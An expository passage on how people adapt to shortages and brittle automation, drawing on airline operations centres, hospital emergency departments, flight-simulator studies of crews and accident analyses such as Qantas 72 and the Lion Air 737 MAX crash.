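Feigh and Pritchett (2010), in *Modeling Work for Cognitive Work Support System Design in Operational Control Centers*, used the control modes to organise their observations at the airlines. In 2008 Feigh had completed a doctoral thesis on designing such support systems, and three years later published a test of a prototype.

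In that test, Feigh (2011, *Incorporating multiple patterns of activity into the design of cognitive work support systems*) found that experts worked in clearly different ways in different control modes. Each design supported the modes it was meant for and disrupted work in others. This supports the earlier suggestion that a decision aid can do harm if it pushes users towards careful planning when time is short. The test also provides direct evidence about tools, whereas the changes in how coordinators dealt with maintenance are evidence about adaptation in general.

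A system with several displays needs a way to choose between them. Feigh and Pritchett planned to leave the choice to the user, because in their experiment with students they had found no reliable way for a computer to detect a person's control mode.

In the second part of that experiment, the researchers interrupted the task after two minutes to say that an aircraft was diverting because of a bomb threat. Ten of the 16 students reported changing control mode. Students who reported a change in either direction were more frustrated, but the interruption did not significantly affect the quality of their solutions. Feigh and colleagues found that the average time between mouse clicks did not reveal the changes in control mode. Users can report changes that the computer misses, but under severe pressure they may not think to switch displays.

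### Who pays for spare capacity in a hospital

Emergency departments can run out of room to adapt. In *Colliding Dilemmas*, Stephens, Woods and colleagues use the term "margin of manoeuvre" for the spare resources and possible actions that let a unit keep working when demand rises unexpectedly. A department's margin includes its free beds and the nurses who can take on another patient. Many departments also treat some patients in chairs, so that staff can quickly turn to the sicker patients in beds if many more people arrive.

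A common threat to this margin is boarding, when patients stay in the emergency department after finishing treatment there because the next unit has not yet taken them. Stephens and colleagues use studies of several hospitals to show how a shortage in one unit can spread to others.

In one study, an intensive care unit delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until staff there had completed certain tests or treatments. A rule requiring one nurse for every intensive care patient may have encouraged this. The delays preserved the intensive care unit's spare capacity, but the emergency department had to use its own beds and staff to care for critically ill patients. The delays may also have harmed the patients, since research has found that critically ill patients do worse when their transfer is delayed.

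The emergency department often remained responsible for these patients after hospital policy had given intensive care authority over them. Feigh and Pritchett warn about this mismatch between responsibility and authority when work is divided between people and machines, but here it arose between two groups of people.

Some emergency departments responded by shifting patients to other wards or hospitals. One moved admitted patients into ward hallways without asking the wards first. This freed space for new arrivals, but the patients came before the wards were ready for them. Other departments turned ambulances away, which some regions forbid because it sends patients to neighbouring hospitals.

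Stephens and colleagues call these methods defensive, because a unit protects its own margin by restricting another unit or taking some of the other's margin. A unit can also reorganise by itself, which they call an autonomous strategy.

One emergency department changed its methods after budget cuts led psychiatric units to delay accepting patients. Psychiatric patients often stayed in the department for long periods and used up its beds and staff. The department used its own resources to set up a special area where one nurse could monitor up to six of these patients, more than a nurse could look after before.

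The department also relaxed its standards for discharging psychiatric patients at weekends, when insurance rules made admitting them difficult. This freed beds, but any harm would fall on the patients and whoever cared for them next. Stephens and colleagues do not report what happened to these patients.

Another department gave up one of its five treatment areas to patients who were waiting for a ward bed, and the wards agreed to provide the nurses. This left the emergency department with less space, but it freed the department's own staff and reduced the pressure on the wards to find beds immediately.

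The hospital studies show how people adapt to shortages of beds, staff and money. They do not test how people respond to brittle automation.

### Three patterns of failure

David Woods and Matthieu Branlat, who worked on the hospital study, describe three general ways adaptation fails. People may fall behind the pace of events, work at cross-purposes, or keep using methods that no longer fit the situation.

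Woods and Branlat call the first pattern decompensation. People keep up with growing demand until they have used up their margin, and then performance collapses. If patients arrive faster than they leave, the time a department has before it is full is

*t*<sub>full</sub> = free spaces ÷ (arrivals per hour − departures per hour)

Suppose an emergency department has six free spaces, with five patients arriving and four leaving each hour. It will be full in six hours. If the intensive care unit and the wards delay admissions, so that only three patients leave each hour, it will be full in three. An overflow area that takes four hours to open would be ready in time in the first case but an hour too late in the second, even if the staff responded in the same way both times.

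Units work at cross-purposes when each protects itself in a way that leaves the whole hospital worse off. Stephens and colleagues give the example of bed hiding, in which a ward reserves a bed it does not immediately need.

Suppose four wards each hide one bed for emergencies, and each ward has a 20% chance of needing its bed on any given night. If their emergencies are independent, two shared beds would be enough on 97% of nights, and the other two could go to patients waiting in the emergency department. Each ward is safer with its own bed, but this leaves the hospital two fewer beds for those patients. Sharing would work less well during an epidemic, when all the wards are likely to need beds at once.

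A defensive method may still help the hospital as a whole, and Stephens and colleagues call for research into when it does. The department that moved patients into ward hallways may be an example, since one study of this practice found that patient outcomes were no worse. It may be easier for several wards to take one extra patient each than for a crowded emergency department to keep them all.

A method becomes outdated when the conditions that made it work change. For example, turning ambulances away may help when one hospital is full and its neighbours have room. If staff keep doing this during a regional epidemic, when every hospital is full, they only lengthen ambulance journeys. The nuclear plant operators who kept following written instructions that no longer fitted the accident made a similar mistake.

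Habits of thought can also become outdated. Emergency medicine staff pride themselves on treating anyone at any time, and staff in other units may come to expect the emergency department to absorb sudden demand. A hospital could keep relying on this after the department has no spare capacity left.

Cooperation might prevent some of these failures, but it takes time and effort. Stephens and colleagues leave open whether a sudden rise in demand makes units less likely to cooperate. The large airline's coordinators consulted maintenance less as disruption grew, but evidence from one airline is not enough to answer the question. Units could agree in advance when to share beds or staff, so they have less to negotiate in a crisis.

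### When a workaround hides a problem

One objection to praising adaptation is that workarounds can hide a bad design and exhaust the people who have to make it work. The dispatchers' finished flight plans did not show how many windows they had opened and closed. As long as the flights left on time, their managers had little reason to replace the program.

Coordinators at the large airline liked its paper schedules because they could scan several feet of paper for possible swaps and write notes on it. But the schedules were out of date as soon as they were printed, and the coordinators had to do much of the sorting in their heads. They had worked at the airline for an average of more than 20 years. Feigh thought this experience was largely why the method worked, and that their successors would need something better.

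The printers also constantly printed unrequested messages on busy days. Coordinators spent time sorting through them and often overlooked or ignored announcements. This supports the concern that coping with a poor tool takes effort when people have the least to spare, but Feigh did not measure fatigue or stress.

Workarounds can also mislead other people. The large airline's maintenance staff often left a broken aircraft listed as available until a coordinator assigned it to a flight. This reduced the official number of aircraft out of service for maintenance, but a coordinator could build a plan around an aircraft that could not fly and then have to start again.

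Workarounds show designers where a tool or procedure fails. Feigh used what she saw to recommend that the airline place a maintenance representative in the operations centre and show messages on a screen where coordinators could sort them. In a paper described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Helena Miton and Joshua Jackson argue more broadly that when a technology requires more thought than one person can manage, people find ways to share or reduce the load, and that these methods can guide the development of later technologies.

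But a workaround can guide a redesign only if someone who can change the design hears about it. At the smaller airline, one flight rarely needed all its scheduled gate time, and staff asked every day to send it off early. The shift manager usually refused because there might be no free gate at the destination. Everyone in the operations centre knew about the request, but Feigh found no apparent way for them to tell the schedule planners about it.

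A manager can't tell whether an adaptation is useful or a hidden hazard just from whether the immediate problem went away. The gate-printer response seems useful because it was temporary, the staff knew what they were neglecting, and they could catch up on the emails afterwards. The paper schedules were more hazardous because they depended on experience that the airline would lose as people retired. A trial with newer coordinators would show how much the schedules depended on that experience.

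The weekend discharges are harder to judge because the emergency department gained the beds, while any harm would have occurred elsewhere. The hospital could compare how often similar patients returned in crisis after weekend and weekday discharges. If they returned much more often after weekend discharges, the department would have freed beds on Saturday by causing emergencies later in the week.

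## Airline crews facing unexpected events in a simulator

Operations centres and hospitals face different problems every day, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation in their methods comes from the people. A flight simulator can give every crew the same problem. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues found that airline crews in a simulator handled the same failures in very different ways.

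In the 2026 study, researchers from Linköping University, Lund University and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) treated the two pilots and the aircraft's automation as one joint cognitive system. Their data came from Man4Gen, a European project that ran from 2012 to 2016. Its founders were concerned about accidents in which experienced pilots with up-to-date training had lost control after an unexpected event, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

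### Two difficult flights

Both experiments took place in NLR's research simulator with working pilots from several airlines. In most crews, the captain and first officer came from the same airline.

In the first experiment, 12 crews flew a Boeing 747-400 towards landing after a long flight. A change in the wind and poor visibility forced them to abandon the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. The autopilot then stopped following the heading the crew had set. During the climb, birds hit the aircraft. One of its four engines failed, and two others surged and stalled until the crew reduced their thrust. The crew could then return to land or stay in the air to diagnose the damage.

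The second experiment used an Airbus A330 leaving Amsterdam. About nine minutes after departure, the oil in the right engine began to overheat. If the crew did nothing for two minutes, they got a warning to shut the engine down. Lightning then struck, and the left thrust lever no longer controlled its engine normally. The autothrust, which sets engine power automatically, still worked in modes that hold the thrust constant, but switched off whenever it had to hold a speed. No manual described this fault, because the scenario's designers had invented it. A storm was also approaching Amsterdam, but other airports, including Brussels, had better weather.

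*Final report of research methods and results* (Rankin, Ekström and colleagues, 2015) describes how the researchers recorded video, sound and simulator data, then interviewed each pilot alone for 5 to 10 minutes. Both pilots also watched the recording together and discussed it for 30 to 45 minutes. Three industry experts scored each crew by how many actions it carried out from a list of desirable ones.

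### Four layers of control

Woltjer and colleagues analysed the flights with Hollnagel's Extended Control Model, which describes four layers of work that go on at the same time, from moment-to-moment control up to the choice of goals. Each layer sets targets for the one below and receives feedback from it. The model differs from Hollnagel's four control modes, which describe how far ahead people plan.

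The bird strike involves all four layers. Tracking is direct control of the aircraft, as when a pilot feels it yaw and pulls back the thrust lever of a surging engine. Regulating means carrying out the tasks in a plan, such as working through the surge checklist and keeping the engine at lower power. Monitoring includes both making and checking the plan, such as finding out the weather and asking the controller for headings back to the runway. At the targeting layer, the crew considers whether the aircraft could complete another go-around on its damaged engines, and chooses a runway or airport accordingly.

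Suppose the engine surges again at the lower power. The pilot notices this while tracking, and the crew has to choose a new power setting, allow more time before the approach and perhaps pick a different runway. A crew that only adjusts the thrust lever never considers the extra time or the runway. Conversely, one crew in the study discussed its engines at length but ran short of time to act.

Automation can take over part of this work. An autopilot that holds a heading does the tracking, but the crew still decides when to use it and checks whether it works. The crew therefore divides the work between people and machines during the flight, within the limits the designers set.

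Three researchers used recordings of two crews to develop categories for what crews said and did. They tried versions with three and five layers before settling on four. Two of the researchers also judged each 747 crew's control mode from how much time the crew seemed to have, how thoroughly it evaluated results and how it chose its actions.

### Making time or running out of it

Crews 6 and 12 in the 747 experiment responded very differently to the bird strike. Crew 6 assessed the engines, acted, assessed them again and acted again, then summed up the situation. It gave itself plenty of time before the second approach. It took five of the seven desired actions for managing the engines and six of the eight for the approach.

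Crew 12 acted immediately, with little assessment of the situation. It had just enough time to deal with the engines while flying away from the runway, but then turned back early and left itself too little time. On the second approach, the pilots acted without first discussing what they knew. They carried out one of the seven desired actions for the engines and one of the eight for the approach.

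The two crews also used the autopilot differently. Crew 6 had switched it off before the heading fault occurred, so the crew did not encounter the fault. During the second approach, they switched the autopilot back on to reduce their workload and checked how well it was working. Crew 12 noticed that the autopilot was not working, disengaged it and did not reconsider.

Flying without the autopilot may not be why crew 12 did badly. The crew had good reason to distrust it. Crew 10 also flew without it, but carried out four of the seven desired actions for the engines and six of the eight for the approach. It gave itself plenty of time to run its procedures and assess the risks.

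The A330 experiment shows more clearly how crews changed their goals. Every crew had to give up its planned flight and decide where to land. Crews 106 and 107 both did this in relatively few steps (28 and 31 recorded activities). Crew 106 asked about the weather at nearby airports, checked how the faults would affect the landing, and discussed the risk of a go-around before going to Brussels. Crew 107 landed at Amsterdam without doing any of these checks.

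Rankin and colleagues report from their interviews that few of the crews that landed at Amsterdam had considered anywhere else, because it was their home base. The weather there surprised most of them. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, 2018) describes coping with surprise as a search for a "frame", a structured picture of the situation that guides attention. A crew that sees the situation as an engine problem will look at the engines and may not ask about the weather until it is close to the airport.

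In the five minutes after the crews decided to abandon the flight, 48% of the Amsterdam crews' recorded activities were actions, compared with 24% for the Brussels crews. The rest were planning. These percentages come from only 27 and 17 activities, respectively, so classifying a few activities differently would change them noticeably.

### How much the crews differed

The table shows the control modes and scores of nine of the 747 crews.

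| Crew | Control mode, engines | Desired actions, engines (of 7) | Control mode, second approach | Desired actions, approach (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactical | 4 | Tactical | 5 |
| 2 | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 2 | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 5 |
| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 3 | Opportunistic, partly scrambled | 0 |
| 5 | Scrambled or opportunistic | 2 | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 3 |
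| 6 | Tactical or strategic | 5 | Strategic or tactical | 6 |
| 8 | Opportunistic | 4 | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 4 |
| 10 | Strategic, partly tactical | 4 | Strategic and tactical | 6 |
| 11 | Opportunistic | 2 | Tactical, then strategic | 6 |
| 12 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 1 | Scrambled, partly opportunistic | 1 |

The researchers chose these nine from the 12 because their scores were towards the high or low end, so the table probably makes the crews look more different than a typical group would.

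Crew 11 was opportunistic in managing the engines but planned well for the approach, although the two tasks largely overlapped in time. A crew can therefore be in different control modes for different parts of its work. This would complicate a support system like the one Feigh and Pritchett proposed for airline managers, which has a separate display for each mode.

In the 747 experiment, Rankin and colleagues also found that the two pilots in a crew often differed considerably in the risks and goals they identified and in what they thought the crew should do first.

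Pilots also hear conflicting advice about automation. In separate interviews with 23 pilots, a common recommendation was to take over and fly by hand when the automation is confusing. But airlines and manufacturers recommend using automation as much as possible. Many of the pilots thought automation could make a confusing situation safer if the crew knew how to control it. Several added that flying by hand takes effort, which can leave less for communication.

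A design that assumes one standard response may not match what crews do, and it may recommend the wrong action when faults combine. In the A330 scenario, the on-screen procedure for hot oil was to shut down the right engine. Once lightning had damaged the left engine's controls, however, the preferred action on the experts' list was to keep the right engine running or restart it. *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (Mohrmann and Field, 2017) notes that this broke the standard procedure. Every crew reduced the right engine to idle, and two later shut it down.

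The autothrust fault raises a similar problem, because a crew that concluded the whole system had failed would lose the use of the modes that still worked. A display listing those modes might give the crew another strategy without requiring them to diagnose the fault.

But designers cannot treat every difference between crews as useful adaptation, since Crew 12 made its situation worse by turning early. A good design would support several workable responses and help a crew recognise when it has time to think.

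### Did planning lead to better results?

Woltjer and colleagues found that crews tended to score higher when they moved regularly between the four layers and worked in a tactical or strategic mode. They say this supports their method, because the industry experts scored the crews independently.

However, the two assessments overlap. The researchers rated a crew's control mode partly by how thoroughly the crew evaluated the situation, and the experts' list included reviewing the aircraft's status and options. A crew that assessed its situation thoroughly would tend to score highly on both.

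The overlap is even clearer in the A330 experiment. The researchers divided the crews into a higher and a lower group using six items about looking ahead, and a crew met one of those items by not landing at Amsterdam. All the crews in the higher group landed at Brussels, but that result is partly a consequence of the scoring. Without that item, one of the Brussels crews ties with one of the Amsterdam crews at three out of five.

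Woltjer and colleagues report that higher-scoring crews spent more effort on setting goals relative to planning, but some crews do not fit this pattern. Crew 110, which met only two of the six items, had about the same ratio of goal-setting to planning as crew 101, which met five.

Even a clear association would not show that planning caused the better results. Pilots who know the aircraft well may both plan more and handle the engines better. Engine trouble may also reduce planning, because it leaves the crew less time. Crew 104 recorded 200 activities and tried to land at Amsterdam twice before going to Brussels. The failed landings may have caused the high number of activities, rather than resulted from it.

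The classification also depended on judgement. The researchers discussed their categories until they fully agreed, which is weaker evidence than agreement between people who classify the same recordings separately. They ran no statistical tests on the relationship between control modes and scores because they did not consider the two scales comparable. They say they used data from ten crews in the A330 experiment, but their detailed results cover nine.

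Surprise is also hard to reproduce in a simulator, because pilots who volunteer for an experiment probably expect something to go wrong. David Woods notes in Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 1* that pilots can respond very differently in a simulator than in comparable real events. The A330 crews also knew from their briefing that they could take as much time as they needed, so the experiment may understate the pressure to land quickly. In the 747 experiment, three crews had already switched off the autopilot, so they didn't experience its failure in the same way as the others.

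### Training crews for surprise

Routine training may not prepare pilots for events that occur in an unfamiliar form. Woltjer and colleagues cite 2013 research by Casner and colleagues in which pilots had difficulty with abnormal events, and their responses varied greatly, when the events were unexpected and differed from their form in training.

The Man4Gen project tried to teach crews a general strategy for unexpected events, which Mohrmann and Field describe in six phases. The crew first stabilises the flight path, deals with immediate threats and makes a short-term plan, all of which should gain time. It then identifies the situation, takes appropriate action and makes a long-term plan, repeating the last three phases as it learns more. Many standard methods instead begin by diagnosing the fault and go through their steps only once.

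They tested the strategy in 2015 with 14 crews in the lightning scenario. Seven crews received a briefing document, a two-hour training session that included a practice flight with a severe fuel leak, and a reference card. Four others received similar training and a new display showing the risks to the aircraft in each phase of flight. The remaining three received neither the training nor the display, but flew the fuel-leak scenario to get used to the simulator.

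Nine of the 14 crews appear to be the A330 crews that Woltjer and colleagues analysed, since the scenario, the crew numbers and the pattern of scores match. Seven of these had the strategy training without the display. They provide the closest comparison of crews with the same preparation, although their airline training may have differed. Three went to Brussels, three landed at Amsterdam, and the seventh first tried Amsterdam twice. The seven crews' scores for managing the route ranged from 38% to 100%.

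Crews given only the strategy training typically spent three minutes longer than untrained crews on immediate threats, although Mohrmann and Field had expected trained crews to spend more time on the later phases. Most trained crews remembered the strategy only partway through the flight, and some then went back over steps they had already taken. A new strategy can add work if a crew has not practised it enough to use it without stopping to think.

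On the full list of 30 desired actions, untrained crews averaged 65%, crews with training alone 65%, and crews with both training and the display 74%. With so few crews, the first two averages are weak evidence about the effect of training. A standard 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from about 16 percentage points worse to 16 points better.

The four crews with the display had a higher average, but the display may not be the reason. They flew an A320 simulator in Germany, whereas the crews with training alone apparently all flew NLR's A330 simulator. Mohrmann and Field found no clear difference in performance between the three groups.

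Across all 14 crews, route management tended to be worse in crews that spent longer on short-term planning and better in those that spent longer on the later phase of taking appropriate action. None of the correlations between behaviour and performance remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of correlations they had tested. Mohrmann and Field recommend longer training, perhaps months before the test, and testing the same crews before and after the training.

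NLR then studied training for startle, a reflex-like reaction to a sudden, intense event, and for surprise, which occurs when events do not match expectations. *Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018), a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, tested a short procedure for regaining composure. Pilots rated it 8.3 out of 10 on average and called out more of what they observed. But their task was to carry out the procedure properly, not to make the best decisions, so these results do not show whether it improved their decisions.

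According to Halldale's *First Look*, other simulator research has found that such methods can improve decisions. An airline has since developed NLR's method further and worked with researchers on a first evaluation in everyday operations. To show that the method makes crews more resilient, an evaluation would need to compare how trained and untrained crews respond to an unfamiliar fault, and not only ask whether crews like the method.

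## Aviation incidents in which automation helped or hindered the crew

Real incidents offer evidence about surprise that simulator experiments can't, because pilots in experiments usually expect something to go wrong and crews on ordinary flights do not. In *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (2025), Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They traced what the automation did in each event and examined how its behaviour contributed to the problem, hindered the crew or helped them.

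### Tracing an incident from the automation's side

Woods (2025) summarises the study in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. Its method is to trace how the roles of people and machines become mismatched with the actual situation, and how these mismatches end.

If a faulty airspeed sensor reads 20 knots too high, the autothrottle reduces power to hold the target speed, and the display shows that speed while the aircraft flies 20 knots slower. An analyst using this method would establish when the autothrottle began acting on the false speed, what the crew could have seen, and which action ended the mismatch.

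Rayo and colleagues reached six main findings:

1. Automated systems can interfere with the crew or with one another. One system may compensate for another's fault until the aircraft is in an unusual state that is harder to recover from.
2. Safeguards against failure can also fail. A missed alert can delay the crew's diagnosis, and a false one can prompt the wrong action.
3. Connections between systems can spread a fault. They can also make duplicate equipment behave almost like a single part, so that one failure defeats all of it.
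4. Faults can be harder to diagnose as automation becomes more complex, because cues are ambiguous or important ones get lost among many alerts.
5. Crews can struggle to keep the automation's settings in step with events. They may not know which system controls what, and control may return to them late and abruptly.
6. Crews may have little time to respond. Automation can speed up a developing problem, or misbehave during a busy phase of flight.

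All six concern hindrance, although the study's title also mentions help. Eighteen cases are enough to show what can happen, but not how often.

One of the study's broader themes is that flight crews play a central part in resolving automation's misbehaviour by reconfiguring it, for example by turning off one system and relying on another. This is a change of strategy in Feigh and Pritchett's sense. The fifth finding is about what makes reconfiguring the automation difficult.

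### Wrong, strong and silent

Woods calls one especially dangerous pattern "wrong, strong and silent". Automation is wrong when its model of the world does not match the actual situation, so its actions suit the model but not the situation. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about such literal-minded machines in 1950.

Automation is strong when it has the authority to act on its own, for example by pushing an aircraft's nose down without the pilot's consent. It is silent when it gives the crew little information about what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. It may also be difficult to redirect, so even a crew that understands the problem cannot easily stop the automation.

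The combination matters more than any one of these properties. A crew can ignore a weak system that gives bad advice, and can often disconnect a strong one if its mistake is obvious. The crew notices a problem later if the system is silent, and may need longer to recover if it is strong. Together, these delays can use up the time a person has to intervene under Pritchett's test.

Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, emphasises the problem of silent automation, whose interface does not convey its state and behaviour. Such automation can contribute to an accident even when it works as designed. Mumaw therefore wants human factors specialists to define what a crew should understand about the automation, both in normal operation and after a failure.

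### Qantas flight 72: two seconds without a choice

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply measurements such as speed and altitude to other systems, began sending brief false values. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit had probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another. For example, an altitude could reach the flight control computers labelled as an angle of attack.

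The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The A330's computers could therefore push the nose down when they received a very high angle-of-attack reading.

The computers filtered out false values by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds when a reading suddenly jumped. But the filter could miss another spike that arrived just as this period ended and treat it as a genuine reading. Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers commanded the aircraft to pitch down.

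The crew had some warning that the data was unreliable, but no indication that it was about to make the aircraft move. The autopilot had disconnected, the captain's speed and altitude readings were fluctuating, and the crew was getting false warnings of both a stall and excessive speed. The first officer's display and the standby instruments still worked.

The first command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reported, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members.

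No crew could have noticed the first command, decided what to do and recovered in under two seconds. Seat belts gave the best protection. At least 60 seated passengers had not fastened theirs, and people without belts were injured much more often and much more severely.

The crew could choose how to handle the rest of the flight. The captain flew by hand, and the crew could compare the faulty display with the instruments that still worked. Because people were badly hurt and the aircraft might pitch down again, the crew declared an emergency and diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, where they landed about 50 minutes after the first upset. ATSB investigators considered the crew's response timely and appropriate.

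The recovery depended on the crew's adaptation, but also on the computers' command ending quickly, at an altitude that left plenty of room. If the command had continued, or had happened near the ground, the same skill might not have been enough.

The ATSB knew of no other case in which this limitation had caused a pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The aircraft were therefore highly reliable, but brittle in this one situation. Airbus later redesigned the filter, which made the aircraft more robust against this pattern of false data, but the crew would still have to handle a different unforeseen fault.

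### Lion Air flight 610: a strategy the crew did not know it needed

Ten years later, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in the official investigation and places Boeing's role at the start of the chain of events.

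The automation at the centre of the accident was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added it to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high. MCAS did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail that pilots adjust, or "trim", to keep the aircraft balanced.

MCAS used the reading from only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On flight 610 that reading was false, so MCAS responded to a steep nose-up angle that did not exist. It could move the stabiliser for about 10 seconds, stop, and start again five seconds later, for as long as the false reading continued.

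The pilots felt the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and the displays on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. They also had to keep pulling back on the controls as the nose grew heavier. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and training, and The Independent reports that this made it hard for the crew to diagnose the problem and apply the right procedure. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the 737 MAX fleet.

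These cues suggested a problem with the speed readings. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. This was a sensible response to the conflicting displays, but following the checklist would not have stopped MCAS.

Two strategies could have kept the aircraft under control. The simpler was to keep trimming the nose back up with the electric switches on the control column. Each use of the switches interrupted MCAS, but MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than they did. Let *t*<sub>M</sub> be how long MCAS moves the stabiliser in one cycle, *t*<sub>P</sub> how long the pilot trims back, and *v* the speed of the pilot's trim as a fraction of MCAS's speed. The crew keeps up only if

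*v* × *t*<sub>P</sub> ≥ *t*<sub>M</sub>

Suppose *v* is 0.75. A pilot who interrupts MCAS after three seconds has to trim back for four seconds to undo the movement, while one who waits the full 10 seconds has to trim back for more than 13. If the pilot interrupts MCAS after three seconds each time but trims back for only two, half of each nose-down movement remains and accumulates over repeated cycles.

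The captain kept control of the aircraft with trim inputs for several minutes, then handed over to the first officer. The first officer's trim inputs were shorter, and the aircraft dived. This strategy worked only while a pilot carried it out fully, and the captain may not have realised how much the first officer needed to know about it.

The second strategy was to switch off electric trim and turn the trim wheel in the cockpit by hand. This was part of the runaway stabiliser checklist, which pilots were supposed to know by heart. After the accidents, people argued fiercely about why crews had applied it so poorly. Van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) caution that understanding what people did in such situations takes effort, even for someone aware of hindsight bias.

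### The crew that coped the day before

The aircraft had developed the same kind of fault on its previous flight. With help from a third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, that crew switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. A few weeks after the accident, Fortune (2018) quoted Cox, a former airline pilot, who wanted to know why one crew could cope with the false stall warning and the trim problem and the next could not.

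The two Lion Air flights are much more comparable with each other than with the Qantas flight, because they shared an aircraft, an airline and a faulty system. The earlier crew had one more strategy, switching off the trim, and a third person who was free to look for it. These may both have mattered. With only one flight on each side, we cannot separate the effect of having another pilot from the effect of what that pilot knew, or from chance.

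The earlier crew's success also did not protect the next crew. The KNKT investigators found no record in the aircraft's log of the continuous stick shaker or the use of the runaway-stabiliser checklist. The mechanics and the next crew therefore lacked the most useful information about the flight. As with the workarounds in airline operations centres, people kept the work going, but not everyone who needed to know about the underlying problem learned of it.

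The second 737 MAX accident happened in Ethiopia in March 2019, after pilots had received guidance about MCAS. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail stopped them from moving the stabiliser with the manual trim wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The procedure gave the crew a second strategy, but it did not work in the state the automation had created. The two accidents killed 346 people.

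Redundancy is valuable, but crews still need to be able to respond when automation fails. A second sensor and a check for disagreement would probably have prevented the MAX accidents, without any change in how people and automation share the work. The accidents could therefore be read as the result of a basic design error that reveals little about resilience. But the Qantas aircraft had three data units, two of which worked correctly, and a false value still reached its flight controls. Redundancy had made that event very rare, but the crew still had to be able to respond to it.

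### Experience, time and the type of failure

In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) reviewed five accidents and 20 reports that pilots had submitted to a confidential database. The review, done for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), included Qantas 72 and both MAX crashes. The other two accidents were US Airways 1549, which landed on the Hudson River after losing both engines, and Qantas 32, which landed safely after an engine broke apart.

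Chandra and colleagues concluded that experienced crews made well-reasoned and well-timed decisions, and that time pressure and workload affected how crews responded. They describe their observations as somewhat speculative. The FAA's sponsors chose the five accidents as relevant examples, and the three crews that saved most or all of the people on board did not face MCAS. Some of the apparent effect of experience may therefore be due to differences in the kind of failure the crews faced.

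The pilots' reports also revealed difficulty deciding when to stop troubleshooting and start planning to land elsewhere. At least one crew in the simulator studies had the same problem.

In a much larger review for a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Perez Gago (2025) analysed final investigation reports from around the world for 2000 to 2024 and assessed whether pilots responded appropriately when a system failed. Appropriate responses were particularly uncommon when the failure involved instruments and navigation, fuel, or autoflight (the systems that fly or guide the aircraft automatically).

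Responses to hydraulic and electrical failures were better than in a study covering 1990 to 2000, but responses to instrument, navigation and autoflight failures were poor in both periods.

Messages from the crew alerting system, which names faults on a cockpit screen, help explain the difference. Pilots responded appropriately more often when such a message was their first sign of an electrical or hydraulic failure. The messages made no substantial difference for failures in the instrument and navigation, fuel, or autoflight systems.

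A message about a faulty instrument may not show the crew which other systems are using its data, whereas a message naming a failed hydraulic pump gives them most of what they need. The systems using the faulty data may also be issuing false alerts. The crew of Qantas 72, for example, received simultaneous warnings that they were flying too slowly and too fast. Perez Gago likewise writes that complex functions and unexpected dependencies between systems make it hard to predict what the aircraft will do next.

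Crews responded appropriately more often in newer generations of aircraft, so the results do not support a simple claim that newer automation makes crews worse at handling failures. Better alerts could explain the difference, but so could differences in training, in the airlines that buy newer aircraft, or in which events authorities investigate. Investigators also judge whether a response was appropriate after they know the outcome and have had months to study the fault.

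Pilots' own accounts include more ordinary problems. Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, examined 496 pilot reports of automation-related failures or errors from 2017 to 2024. The reports described missed altitude restrictions, unstable approaches, terrain warnings and mistakes in programming the flight computer. Hörhager also identified distraction, dependence on automatic flight and loss of skill.

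Bainbridge's suggestion that operators regularly practise manual control would address the last of these. Aerospace America reports that Pritchett told a conference the FAA had issued a safety alert encouraging pilots to fly by hand more. Pritchett suggested automating dull work, such as routine radio calls, and leaving pilots enough flying to preserve their skills. But more practice would have done little to help the crew of flight 610, who were already flying by hand and lacked information about the system counteracting their inputs.

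### The flights that accident files leave out

Accident files omit most flights on which people handled automation problems so well that nothing serious happened, which can make people look more dangerous than they are. The files can also make automation look more dangerous than it is, because they omit most of the pilot errors that it kept from becoming accidents.

Suppose that investigators could count every relevant event in an airline industry over several years:

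| Event | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Automation misbehaves and the crew has to recover | 10 | 990 |
| The crew makes an error and automation has to catch it | 5 | 1,495 |

Crews recovered in 99% of the cases that depended on them, and automation caught 99.7% of the errors that depended on it, so removing either safeguard could cause far more accidents than it prevented. Someone who studied only the 15 accidents would miss these successes and might recommend less automation, because it misbehaved in two-thirds of them.

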